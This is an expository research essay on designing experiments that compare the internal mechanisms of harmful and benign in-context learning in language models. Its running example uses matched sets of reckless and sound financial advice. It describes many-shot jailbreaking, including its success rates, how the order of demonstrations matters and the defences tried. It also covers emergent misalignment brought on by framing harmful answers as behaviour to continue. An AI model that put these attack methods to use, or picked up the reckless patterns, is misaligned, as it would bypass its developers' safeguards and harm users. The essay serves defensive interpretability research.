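# Experimental designs for comparing mechanisms of harmful and benign in-context learning

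## What it would mean for harmful and benign learning to share a mechanism

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For instance, if a prompt contains a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one, the model will usually continue the pattern by labelling it. Each example is called a demonstration, or shot, and normally consists of a request and an answer. In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020 and is now a common way to steer a model.

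Models also learn unwelcome patterns from demonstrations, such as wrong answers, reckless advice and a readiness to help with dangerous requests. It is an open question whether they learn these through the same mechanism as harmless patterns. Researchers can test this in open-weight models by reading and altering internal activations as the model runs. But "the same mechanism" and "harmful in-context learning" each have several meanings, and a study that leaves either one vague can support almost any conclusion.

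### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. The residual stream behaves as a running sum. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the input to any component as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

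Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on each token's numbers separately. Whatever a model takes from a demonstration can therefore reach the answer only through attention heads, which is why so many of the experiments study them.

A well-studied example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given "A B … A", it promotes "B". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that such heads, including fuzzier versions that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large models with MLPs. They also measured in-context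 learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, which covers more than learning from demonstrations. A single general-purpose learning mechanism is therefore a serious hypothesis, but researchers studying harmful demonstrations can't assume it.

Researchers find out what a model component does by interfering with it. One way is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines as overwriting some activations (the numbers a component produces) in one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. The run that supplies the activations is the donor, and the run that receives them is the recipient. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, a model prefers "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after "The key on the cabinet".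 If copying one attention head's activation from the singular run into the plural run moves the model towards "is", that head was carrying information about grammatical number.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher can set the activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on some other prompt. The last option is the same operation as patching, used for a different purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists these variants along with random replacement. Hanna and colleagues pass on a warning that zeros can fall outside the range a model normally works in, which can break the model even if the component was unimportant.

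### Three behaviours under one name

Harmful in-context learning covers at least three behaviours: copying false labels, taking up reckless advice, and answering requests that developers trained the model to refuse.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models, eight of them without instruction tuning, classification prompts in which every demonstration had a wrong label. The labels were swapped consistently, so that plants, for example, were always marked "sport". With forty such demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with correct ones. Its errors reflected the swap, as it chose the swapped label about twice as often as at the start. The researchers also read off the model's provisional answer at each layer. They found that true and false demonstrations had similar effects in the early layers and then diverged sharply,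 in GPT-J between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. They traced part of the divergence to late attention heads that attend to earlier false labels and copy them.

With reckless advice, by contrast, the harmful pattern spreads to topics the demonstrations didn't cover, which is usually called emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed a Gemini model eight pieces of risky financial or extreme-sports advice and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other topics. The rate of misaligned replies stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as previous answers for the model to continue. The gap remained when they dropped every question close to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime. Several other frontier and open-weight models showed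 no gap.

Many-shot jailbreaking is the best-known way to get answers to requests a model would normally refuse. The prompt contains a long invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with such requests, followed by a new request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reported that on requests about deception, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time after one demonstration of compliance and 73% of the time after 205. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested four newer open-weight models with up to 128 demonstrations. Compliance rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but stayed low throughout in GPT-OSS-20B.

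A result for one of these behaviours may not hold for the others. An attention head can produce a false label by copying a single word from the prompt, but the prompt contains no answer to a new dangerous request. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations from other topics still worked on requests about deception if they were diverse enough, which suggests that the model had picked up something more abstract than a word. The models also differ. A base model without safety training has no trained refusal to overcome, so an experiment on one may find no gate because training never created one. Reckless advice also depends on the framing of the text in a way that nobody has shown for the other two behaviours.

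Even a single paper can cover more than one category. Besides dangerous requests, Anil and colleagues tested yes/no questions about malign personality traits and harmless questions that the assistant in the demonstrations answered with insults. Only the dangerous requests involve complying with something the model would otherwise refuse to discuss.

Benign in-context learning means picking up from demonstrations a harmless pattern that the model would not otherwise follow, such as ending every answer with the name of a colour. Helpful answers to ordinary questions don't count, because the model gives those without demonstrations.

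### The power-law parallel

The suspicion that harmful and benign learning share a mechanism comes largely from the shape of a curve. Anil and colleagues measured how improbable a model found the harmful answer after *n* demonstrations, and fitted this law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer, so lower values mean a more successful attack. *C* sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how fast it falls as shots accumulate, and *K* is the lower limit it approaches as the prompt grows. If *K* is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. With the invented values *C* = 4, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the left side is 4 after one shot, 1 after sixteen and 0.25 after 256. The harmful answer's typical probability is then about 2%, 37% and 78%,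 respectively.

The power law held for all the harmful tasks Anil and colleagues tried. It also held, in the same form, for six datasets unrelated to jailbreaking, including trivia questions, logic puzzles and tests of common sense. They offered this parallel as "some evidence" for their hypothesis that the mechanisms behind many-shot jailbreaking resemble those behind in-context learning generally. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account for general readers, says that the attack "can be seen as a special case of in-context learning". *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the harmful result, at least, is not specific to one company's model.

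Jailbreaking by demonstration is plainly in-context learning in terms of behaviour, but the curves can't show whether it uses the same parts of the model as benign in-context learning.

Averaging out noise and reducing a distraction's share of attention are different processes, but they can produce the same power-law exponent. The clearest illustration is a toy model in Anil and colleagues' own appendix, in which one attention head attends equally to every shot and passes on the average, $h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the contribution of shot *i*. As shots accumulate, this average settles towards a fixed value *v*. The remaining random error changes the expected probability of success by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, so that probability approaches its limit as a power law with exponent −1. Now suppose instead that all shots contribute the same thing, so there is no random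 error, but the head spends some of its attention on the marker that opens the text. If the marker's attention score is lower than each shot's by δ, its share of the attention is $e^{-\delta}/(n + e^{-\delta})$, which also shrinks roughly as 1/*n* and so gives the same exponent.

Other formulas fit the data about as well as the power law. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a power law, a bounded power law, a logistic curve and a law derived from Bayesian updating to the learning curves of seven instruction-tuned models. The average errors, on a normalised scale, ran from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that language models are Bayesian learners. We should be equally cautious about inferring that harmful and benign learning share a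 mechanism because their curves have the same form.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger version of the parallel. It models learning from demonstrations as a change in the model's belief that some concept, such as a particular persona, applies. The resulting S-shaped law covered three harmful personas and two that were not necessarily harmful, and its predictions for held-out data correlated with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.98 on average. The law predicts behaviour impressively well, but many internal arrangements could carry out the same updating, including two sets of heads that each follow the law.

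The original comparison also used mismatched models. Anil and colleagues ran the six benign datasets on Claude 2.0's base model, and most of the jailbreaking experiments on Claude 2.0 itself. The benign curves therefore come from a model without the safety training that matters most here.

The law's fitted parameters are more informative than its shape. When Anil and colleagues tracked the law through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, harmful answers became less likely at the outset, but the exponent did not fall, so each further demonstration still had its effect. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and came to a similar view, that alignment had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without changing its learnability. These results are consistent with a general learner that safety training cannot alter without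 impairing everything else it does, but also with a separate learner for harmful patterns that training failed to alter.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the final-token activations of harmful queries in two open-weight models. As the number of harmful demonstrations rose from one to sixteen, the activations moved gradually from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of benign ones. The researchers interpret this drift as implicit fine-tuning, in which, to a first approximation, reading *N* demonstrations shifts the activations in the same direction as training on those *N* examples would.

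The approximation assumes small, smooth changes, and the derivation doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the two processes are equivalent. More importantly here, the algebra doesn't depend on the examples being harmful, so harmless demonstrations should cause a drift by the same formula. The account is therefore consistent with a shared mechanism but doesn't test for one, because a formula for the overall shift doesn't identify which attention heads produce it.

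### What "same" can mean

Suppose a researcher has located the parts of a model that matter for learning from harmful demonstrations and the parts that matter for learning from benign ones. Saying that the two kinds of learning share a mechanism could mean that both sets of parts are the same components, that they produce the same representation, or that each set can perform the other's function.

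Shared components are the easiest kind of sameness to measure. Researchers call the small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour a circuit, and they often compare two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures structural overlap with this ratio, called intersection over union. A high ratio can mean very little, because two tasks can overlap heavily just through components that the model uses for every task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that every MLP appeared in every circuit it examined, and that removing the part common to all tasks shrank the circuits to half their size or less.

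Low overlap is also hard to interpret. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the ten most important heads for each of two harmless tasks, naming an object's colour and working out who received something in a sentence. The tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large but none in the bigger GPT-2 XL. Finding different heads for harmful and benign demonstrations therefore does not prove that harmful learning has a distinct mechanism, unless someone has measured how far comparable harmless tasks differ in the same model. A benign reference pair can provide that baseline. It consists of two benign sets of demonstrations that differ from each other about as much as the harmful set differs from its benign match.

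Sameness of representation concerns what the components write into the residual stream. Studies of in-context learning have found activations, called task vectors, that carry the demonstrated task. Adding a task vector while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations can make it perform the task. Researchers build one kind, the function vector, by summing the outputs of selected heads. Tasks can share components but have different representations, as in the toy model above, where every task passes through one head that writes a different vector for each. Different heads could also write nearly the same vector for different tasks.

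Interchangeable function is the most demanding sense of a shared mechanism, and testing it requires an intervention. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task after they corrupt everything outside the circuit. They score faithfulness as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where *b* is the whole model's performance on normal inputs, *b′* is its performance on corrupted inputs, and *m* is its performance with only the circuit intact. A score of 1 means that the model performs as well with only the circuit intact as it does whole. They found that circuits with high overlap could still differ in faithfulness, and concluded that overlap "is no substitute for measuring faithfulness".

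The same test works across tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* runs a model on task A with only the circuit for task B intact, then divides the score by the one achieved with A's own circuit. The paper notes that a circuit may support another task even when the two circuits share few connections. To compare harmful and benign learning, an experimenter would keep only the circuit found with benign demonstrations, check whether the model can still learn from harmful ones, and then do the reverse. A shared mechanism would not require the activations to be interchangeable in every respect. A vector that carries "reply with an insult" should have a different effect from one that carries "reply in rhyme", even if one mechanism produced both.

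### Three hypotheses, and what depends on them

Under the one-mechanism hypothesis, the same components build the same kind of representation from any demonstrations and turn it into behaviour. Harmful patterns would need more demonstrations only because the model is initially less likely to produce them.

The shared learner with a gate also has a single mechanism that learns from all demonstrations, but a separate mechanism decides whether harmful behaviour is produced. Dai and Patel's behavioural results suggest something like this in one model but not in another. They started every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase and checked whether the model copied it. Llama-3.1-8B used the neutral phrase "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned the format even when it declined the request. When the phrase signalled agreement, Gemma-4-31B copied it in 52.1% of compliant answers and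 0.1% of refusals. Dai and Patel take this to mean that refusal controls whether Gemma attends to the demonstrations at all. The outputs do not establish this, because Gemma may have learned the format and then replaced the whole answer with a refusal. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining its activations.

According to the separate-learners hypothesis, the components that learn from demonstrations differ more between harmful and benign tasks than between one benign task and another. The late heads that copy false labels are the obvious candidates for components specific to harmful learning. The evidence for them is weak so far, because Halawi and colleagues compared false labels with true ones, and a model that can already predict the true label has little to learn from seeing it.

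Harmful and benign learning could share a mechanism even if harmful and benign demonstrations have different effects. Dai and Patel mixed demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests and demonstrations of compliance with ordinary ones. If the models had simply learned that the assistant complies, the two kinds would have been interchangeable, but they were not in any of the four models. Adding ordinary demonstrations made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with a harmful request, had no detectable effect on OLMo, and made GPT-OSS very slightly more likely to comply. A single learner that is sensitive to content would also learn different things from different examples. The experiment therefore provides evidence about what the models learn but doesn't show which parts of them do the learning.

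These hypotheses are not exhaustive, and harmful and benign learning could share a mechanism to some degree rather than entirely or not at all. The degree of sharing could also vary with the model and the behaviour. For example, learning from false labels might depend on specialised copying heads, while jailbreaking might depend on a general learner and a gate.

The answer matters most to people who build defences. Learning from examples is among the most useful things a language model does, and a defence that destroyed it would not be worth using. If one mechanism does everything, weakening the response to harmful demonstrations will also weaken the response to harmless ones. Anil and colleagues warned that if the circuits are shared, protecting a model without compromising its general ability to learn in context "may prove challenging". If there is a gate, developers can strengthen it without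 changing the learner. If the learners are separate, developers might be able to remove the harmful one.

Defences that change the prompt rather than the model partly avoid this problem. Anil and colleagues cut the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 2% by putting a warning before and after it, but called for tests of how much such warnings reduce the model's usefulness. Chen and colleagues, who append a single demonstration of a refusal, tested their defence on benchmarks of general ability and long-context work. They report that scores held up, but learning a new pattern from examples is at most a small part of what those benchmarks measure.

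Being wrong about whether harmful and benign learning share a mechanism would do the most damage when a defender removes attention heads. Halawi and colleagues removed five heads, about 1% of the total, and closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false and true demonstrations, with almost no loss when the labels were true. But the model would have given most of those true labels without any demonstrations, so the test could not show whether the same five heads also help it learn harmless patterns that are new to it.

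## Building demonstration sets that differ only in harmfulness

If the harmful demonstrations in a study are about weapons and the benign ones are about baking, any difference inside the model might come from the subject matter. Researchers therefore need a matched set, meaning a harmful and a benign set of demonstrations that are alike in topic, style, length, format and order. To build one, they choose the behaviour, write or rewrite pairs of demonstrations, match them, check the match, and freeze the sets before the main experiment. The match will never be perfect, because making advice harmful means changing some of its words. Researchers aim to keep the remaining differences small, measure them, and test how much differences of that size matter between two benign sets.

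In a running example from personal finance, both sets contain the same questions about savings, debt and investment. One set pairs them with reckless answers, which recommend gambles the person asking can't afford, and the other with sound answers, which recommend what a careful adviser would. The researcher then asks the model new financial questions, checks whether it answers recklessly, and looks for the components responsible.

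### Choosing the behaviour and writing the pairs

How to write the pairs depends largely on the behaviour chosen. Researchers also need to pilot that behaviour, because if the harmful demonstrations don't change the model's output, there is no learning to explain.

For false labels, both sets use the same inputs and only the labels differ, so a film review marked "positive" in one set is marked "negative" in the other. No other method matches topic, style, length, format and order so closely, but it leaves very little harm to study, because a wrong label on a film review hurts nobody. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used a more extreme version of this design, with artificial token sequences. Each input had two coherent answers, such as the last step of a sequence or the first, and the researchers simply designated one of them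 as misaligned. Such data can show how a learned pattern spreads, but the result may not apply to patterns that are actually harmful. Changing the labels also changes what the demonstrations teach, as *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) notes. Consistently swapped labels teach a new rule, true labels teach little, and randomly permuted labels teach no rule.

Researchers can rewrite each request that a model would refuse as a safe one. For example, "How can I cheat in my chemistry exam?" might become "How can I revise for my chemistry exam?" Dai and Patel made one of their benign pools this way, keeping the general sentence structure. However, the key words still differ, and someone has to write new answers, which may differ in length and style. Rewording also can't change the fact that the model would have refused the harmful request but answered the safe one, so only the harmful set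 demonstrates anything new.

Keeping the sentence structure is still worthwhile, because models' activations strongly reflect phrasing. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate. But when GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of the requests and kept their grammar and length, the probes labelled 63% to 92% of these safe rewrites as harmful. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o paraphrased the safe rewrites to remove the telltale phrasing. The models could recognise harm, since they classified at least 96% of requests correctly when asked directly. But a researcher comparing sets with unmatched phrasing could easily mistake a representation of blunt how-to questions for a representation of harm.

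For reckless advice, each question receives one reckless and one sound answer, so the questions match exactly, but the answers are harder to match. Askin and colleagues generated thousands of such pairs, including financial ones, but they asked for a confident, professional tone in the harmful answers and for caution and referrals in the safe ones. A model could learn the difference in tone rather than the difference in advice.

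*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers a better starting point. In that study, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including personal finance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. Fine-tuning on the subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on the obvious ones, so making the errors less blatant need not weaken the effect.

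The finance example uses this third method because it combines real harm with identical questions. The two sets of answers still need to be matched for tone and length, and even then only the reckless answers differ from how the model would answer by default.

### Topic, style, length and order

If the harmful and benign sets cover different topics, mechanisms they share can look separate. For example, if only the harmful set mentions chemicals, attention heads that respond to chemical vocabulary will seem specific to harm. Using the same questions in both sets prevents this error. When the questions can't be identical, researchers can measure the remaining mismatch by counting the subjects in each set and computing the distance between the sets' sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together). A shared topic can cause the opposite error, because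 two prompts about money may produce similar activations regardless of what their answers teach. Researchers can estimate how much similarity comes from the topic by recording activations on financial text that contains no demonstrations.

The task in a demonstration matters as well as its domain. Askin and colleagues crossed three domains with four tasks: giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts from the same domain. Learning from demonstrations may not follow the same pattern, but comparing reckless financial advice with sound financial summaries would be careless, because the two sets differ in task as well as harmfulness.

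Questions also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. "Should I put my bonus into shares?" leaves more than "What is compound interest?" Askin and colleagues had a language model rate this room as low, medium or high for each prompt before seeing any answers, and the higher-rated prompts produced more misalignment after fine-tuning. The same rating would help a researcher balance the financial questions used for testing.

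Style is harder to match because reckless advice tends to be breezier and less hedged than sound advice. If the styles differ, an attention head that responds to confident wording would look specific to harm. But giving both sets the same striking style can hide a real difference. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes versions of a risky-advice dataset with answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse, and the questions unchanged. If both finance sets were in verse, the components that learn verse would show up in both and could obscure any difference in how the model learns the advice.

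One writer, or one model, should therefore produce both answers in a plain style under the same instructions about tone. If the tone still follows the content, the researcher can write both reckless and sound advice in confident and cautious versions, and estimate the effects of content and tone separately. Counts of hedges, referrals and exclamation marks measure some of the remaining differences in style, and raters who don't know the purpose of the study can score confidence. Small differences in wording are worth controlling because, as *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* reports, demonstrations with reworded inputs can impair performance even when they remain correct.

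Length can affect a model independently of content. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), a prompt was padded by repeating a good demonstration. Quality stayed constant, but the added length alone pushed performance below baseline. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that long filler text alone can change whether a model refuses. If the reckless answers are shorter than the sound ones, part of their effect may come from length. If both prompts are very long, their length may cause the model to fail on both, which could be mistaken for a shared mechanism.

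The lengths should match within each pair as well as on average. Tokens are a better unit than words, since they are what the model processes. Dai and Patel cut every demonstration off at 2,000 characters, which limits the longest ones but leaves the shorter ones unequal. For the finance sets a cut-off would be risky, because sound answers often put their warnings at the end. The researcher should report the mean and spread of the lengths in each set, along with the standardised difference:

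$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{reckless}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sound}}}{s}$$

Here the bars mark average lengths and *s* is the pooled standard deviation. If the averages were 34 and 38 tokens and the standard deviation were 8, *d* would be −0.5. The reckless answers would then be half a standard deviation shorter, which is enough to justify more editing.

The order of demonstrations matters because later ones can have more influence. In prompts with 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations, Dai and Patel found that models complied with a harmful request more often when the harmful demonstrations came last than when they came first. The difference was about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Ending a set with its most extreme example may therefore exaggerate the set's effect, and similar endings may hide differences between two sets. The simplest remedy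 is to put the two members of each pair in the same position, run both sets in the same several random orders, and report how much the results vary between orders.

### Prompt format and framing

Differences in prompt format can outweigh the pattern being taught. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven simple relations, such as a word and its opposite, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. When the formats differed, vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal, pointing in almost unrelated directions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations within one type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

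A researcher who presents reckless advice as a chat and sound advice as a multiple-choice quiz could mistake a difference in format for a difference in mechanism. Presenting both as a chat prevents this error, but the shared format may make the two sets look alike regardless of what they teach. Both sets need the same template, system message, separators and final cue, so that the prompts are identical character for character once the questions and answers are deleted. Repeating the experiment in a second template shows whether the result depends on the first.

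Format also includes what the prompt sets the model up to do with the text. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who presented the same harmful answers, word for word, as demonstrations and as documents. The documents contained only the answers, while the demonstrations also included the questions and ended with an open slot for the assistant's next answer.

They repeated the comparison with ten non-overlapping sets of eight answers for each subject, finance and sports. The gaps of 30 to 32 percentage points are averages over these sets. The gap was positive for every set, but ranged from 11 to 41 points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports. Two studies that each used a single set of eight finance answers could therefore have reported effects that differed almost fourfold, even with the same model and method.

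The gap also appeared with 35 new questions and four new templates, where it ranged from 51 to 68 points. The new questions came from sets designed to bring out particular traits, which probably explains the larger gap. Human annotators who did not know which condition a reply came from found nearly the same contrast as the language model that scored the full experiment.

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways at once, so Liu and colleagues built a "format ladder" that presents the same eight financial answers in eight ways. Each row of the table covers 128 replies.

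| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---:|
| Questions and answers, as demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Documents without an introductory header | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
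| Documents, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once a label presented the answers as bad examples or as somebody else's cases. Documents, which had no effect before, had the largest effect of any condition when the prompt asked the model to imitate them. The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue. The percentages are less reliable than the ten-draw results because the ladder used only one set of answers.

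A second experiment tested whether the instruction to continue the pattern would cause misalignment regardless of the documents' content. Liu and colleagues tested harmful and safe documents with both a neutral prompt and a prompt to continue the pattern. Their first safe documents were about 17 words long and the harmful ones about 33, so length could have explained a difference in results. They rewrote each safe document to be within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart and repeated the test on 35 questions unrelated to either subject. With the instruction to continue, harmful documents led to misaligned replies 54.3% of the time in both subjects, while safe documents led to none.

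This experiment is a good example of finding and removing a mismatch, but it doesn't compare harmful and benign learning. It measured only misalignment, so a model that had learned a great deal from the safe documents would still have scored zero. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts the same result, since following a behaviour is harmful only when the behaviour itself is harmful.

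The next experiment varied who appeared to have written the answers. The harmful text appeared either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a tool, an external program it had called. Each version came with or without a closing instruction to continue the pattern. Without the instruction, misalignment stayed below 5% in every condition. With it, Gemini's rate on the financial material rose to 52.4% after assistant turns and 44.8% after tool outputs, while Grok 4.1's rates were 35.2% and 1.0%. The models differed in a similar way on the sports material. The evidence that Grok responds differently to tool outputs is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the experiment used three draws and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Even so, a researcher who put harmful demonstrations in assistant turns and benign ones in tool outputs could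 mistake an effect of placement for an effect of harmfulness.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents because they gave no misaligned replies in either condition, though this screening covered only 32 replies per condition. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap for false beliefs and almost none for finance. Liu and colleagues found no consistent gap among open-weight Qwen and Mistral models, even though they gave some of them as many as 128 demonstrations. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

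The mechanism is hard to study because the clearest effects occurred in closed models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B could be studied instead, since 20.3% of its replies were misaligned when financial prompts asked it to continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues found a direction in its activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and that instruction. But subtracting the direction reduced misalignment no more convincingly than subtracting control directions did, and adding it reduced misalignment rather than increasing it. They make no causal claim about the direction.

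The finance experiment can be less demanding because it tests new financial questions, so the reckless pattern doesn't have to spread to unrelated subjects. It still needs a pilot on the chosen open-weight model. If the pilot shows that an instruction to continue is necessary, both sets must include it. Both sets must also have the same number of demonstrations. Gemini's misalignment after financial demonstrations fell from 39.7% with eight demonstrations to 7.8% with 64, although Liu and colleagues used a single pool for that test and could not tell whether number, length or content caused the drop.

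### Checking the match

Researchers often run a significance test on two sets of items and treat them as matched if the difference is not significant. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found this error throughout research on language and the brain. In one journal, 58 of 86 relevant papers ran such tests on their materials, and 47 of those took a non-significant result as evidence of a match. The test can miss a large difference when there are few items and detect a trivial one when there are many. It is also meant for inferring whether reckless and sound answers differ in length in general, while a researcher only needs to know whether the answers in these sets do, which can be measured directly.

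Sassenhagen and Alday recommend reporting means, spreads and standardised differences, and including the remaining mismatches as covariates in the final analysis, which then estimates their effects alongside that of harm. Matching is still necessary, because if the reckless answers are nearly always shorter and more confident, the analysis can't reliably separate the effects of harm, length and confidence.

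Summary figures cover only the features someone thought to measure, but a simple text classifier can find differences in others. This problem has arisen in research on membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets used to compare texts seen in training with supposedly similar unseen ones. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text, could tell the two groups apart without using the language model. It often did better than the published methods, so nobody could attribute those methods' success to the model's memory.

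Harmful and benign datasets can differ in wording as well as harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases separated standard harmful and benign sets with 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Any difference in how a model internally processes such sets could therefore reflect vocabulary rather than harmfulness.

The researcher runs the test by training the classifier on part of the data and scoring it on the rest, because a classifier can always find some combination of words that distinguishes the texts it trained on. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) uses an 80/20 split. *FiMMIA* (2025) divides the data into five parts, holds out each in turn, and averages the results. In a matched set, the reckless and sound answers to one question should go into the same part.

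The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen benign one. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the AUC should be about 50%. The reckless and sound answers can't come from the same distribution because they recommend different things, so a classifier given the full text should be able to distinguish them. Forcing the AUC down to 50% would probably mean removing the harm.

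Researchers should therefore test whether a classifier can tell the harmful and benign sets apart without seeing the advice. One version uses only length, punctuation, sentence structure and common function words. Another uses the full answer but replaces the words that carry the recommendation, such as the names of investments, with a neutral placeholder. A third uses only the questions, which can't distinguish the finance sets because both contain the same ones. If any of these classifiers does clearly better than chance, its most heavily weighted features show what to edit. Researchers should then test the revised method for building the sets on new pairs, since repeated editing can lower one classifier's accuracy on one batch without making the sets any more alike.

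A score near 50% is weak evidence when the test is small. If the classifier is guessing, the standard error of the AUC for $n_1$ harmful and $n_2$ benign items is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

With 40 items of each kind, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce results anywhere between 37% and 63%. With 400 of each, it is about 2 points. A prompt may need only eight demonstrations, but checking that the harmful and benign sets match requires several hundred pairs.

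After so much editing, some reckless answers may have become harmless, and some sound ones may contain mistakes. Raters who can't see the labels should confirm that the advice still differs in the intended way. Liu and colleagues, for instance, used their scoring model to confirm that every length-matched safe document was aligned and coherent.

### The benign reference pair

The reckless and sound finance sets will still differ in more than harm. The two sets in the benign reference pair should differ from each other about as much as the finance sets do, so this pair shows how large an internal difference to expect without harm.

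In the running example, both reference sets contain the same gardening questions. One gives the usual advice, and the other gives equally workable advice that always involves growing the plants in pots. Like the preference for gambles, the preference for pots is consistent and is one the model would not show without demonstrations, but following it does no harm.

Making the second gardening set wrong, for example by recommending shade for plants that need sun, could spoil the reference comparison. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that fine-tuning on incorrect answers produced broad misalignment even when the subject was car maintenance or mathematics. If wrong gardening advice engages the same mechanisms as reckless financial advice, comparing the two would hide the effect of harm. Changing only the style would avoid this problem, but a pair that differs only in capital letters is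 too superficial a baseline for a pair that differs in what it recommends.

The researcher compares reckless with sound finance, compares pot-based with usual gardening, and then compares the two results. Comparing reckless finance directly with gardening would bring back the difference in topic. If *D* is any measure of how differently the model processes two sets, the quantity of interest is

$$D(\text{reckless finance},\ \text{sound finance}) - D(\text{pot gardening},\ \text{usual gardening})$$

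Suppose the two finance sets share six of their ten most important attention heads. If the gardening sets share nine, harm might explain the difference. If they also share six, the finance result is not evidence of separate learners.

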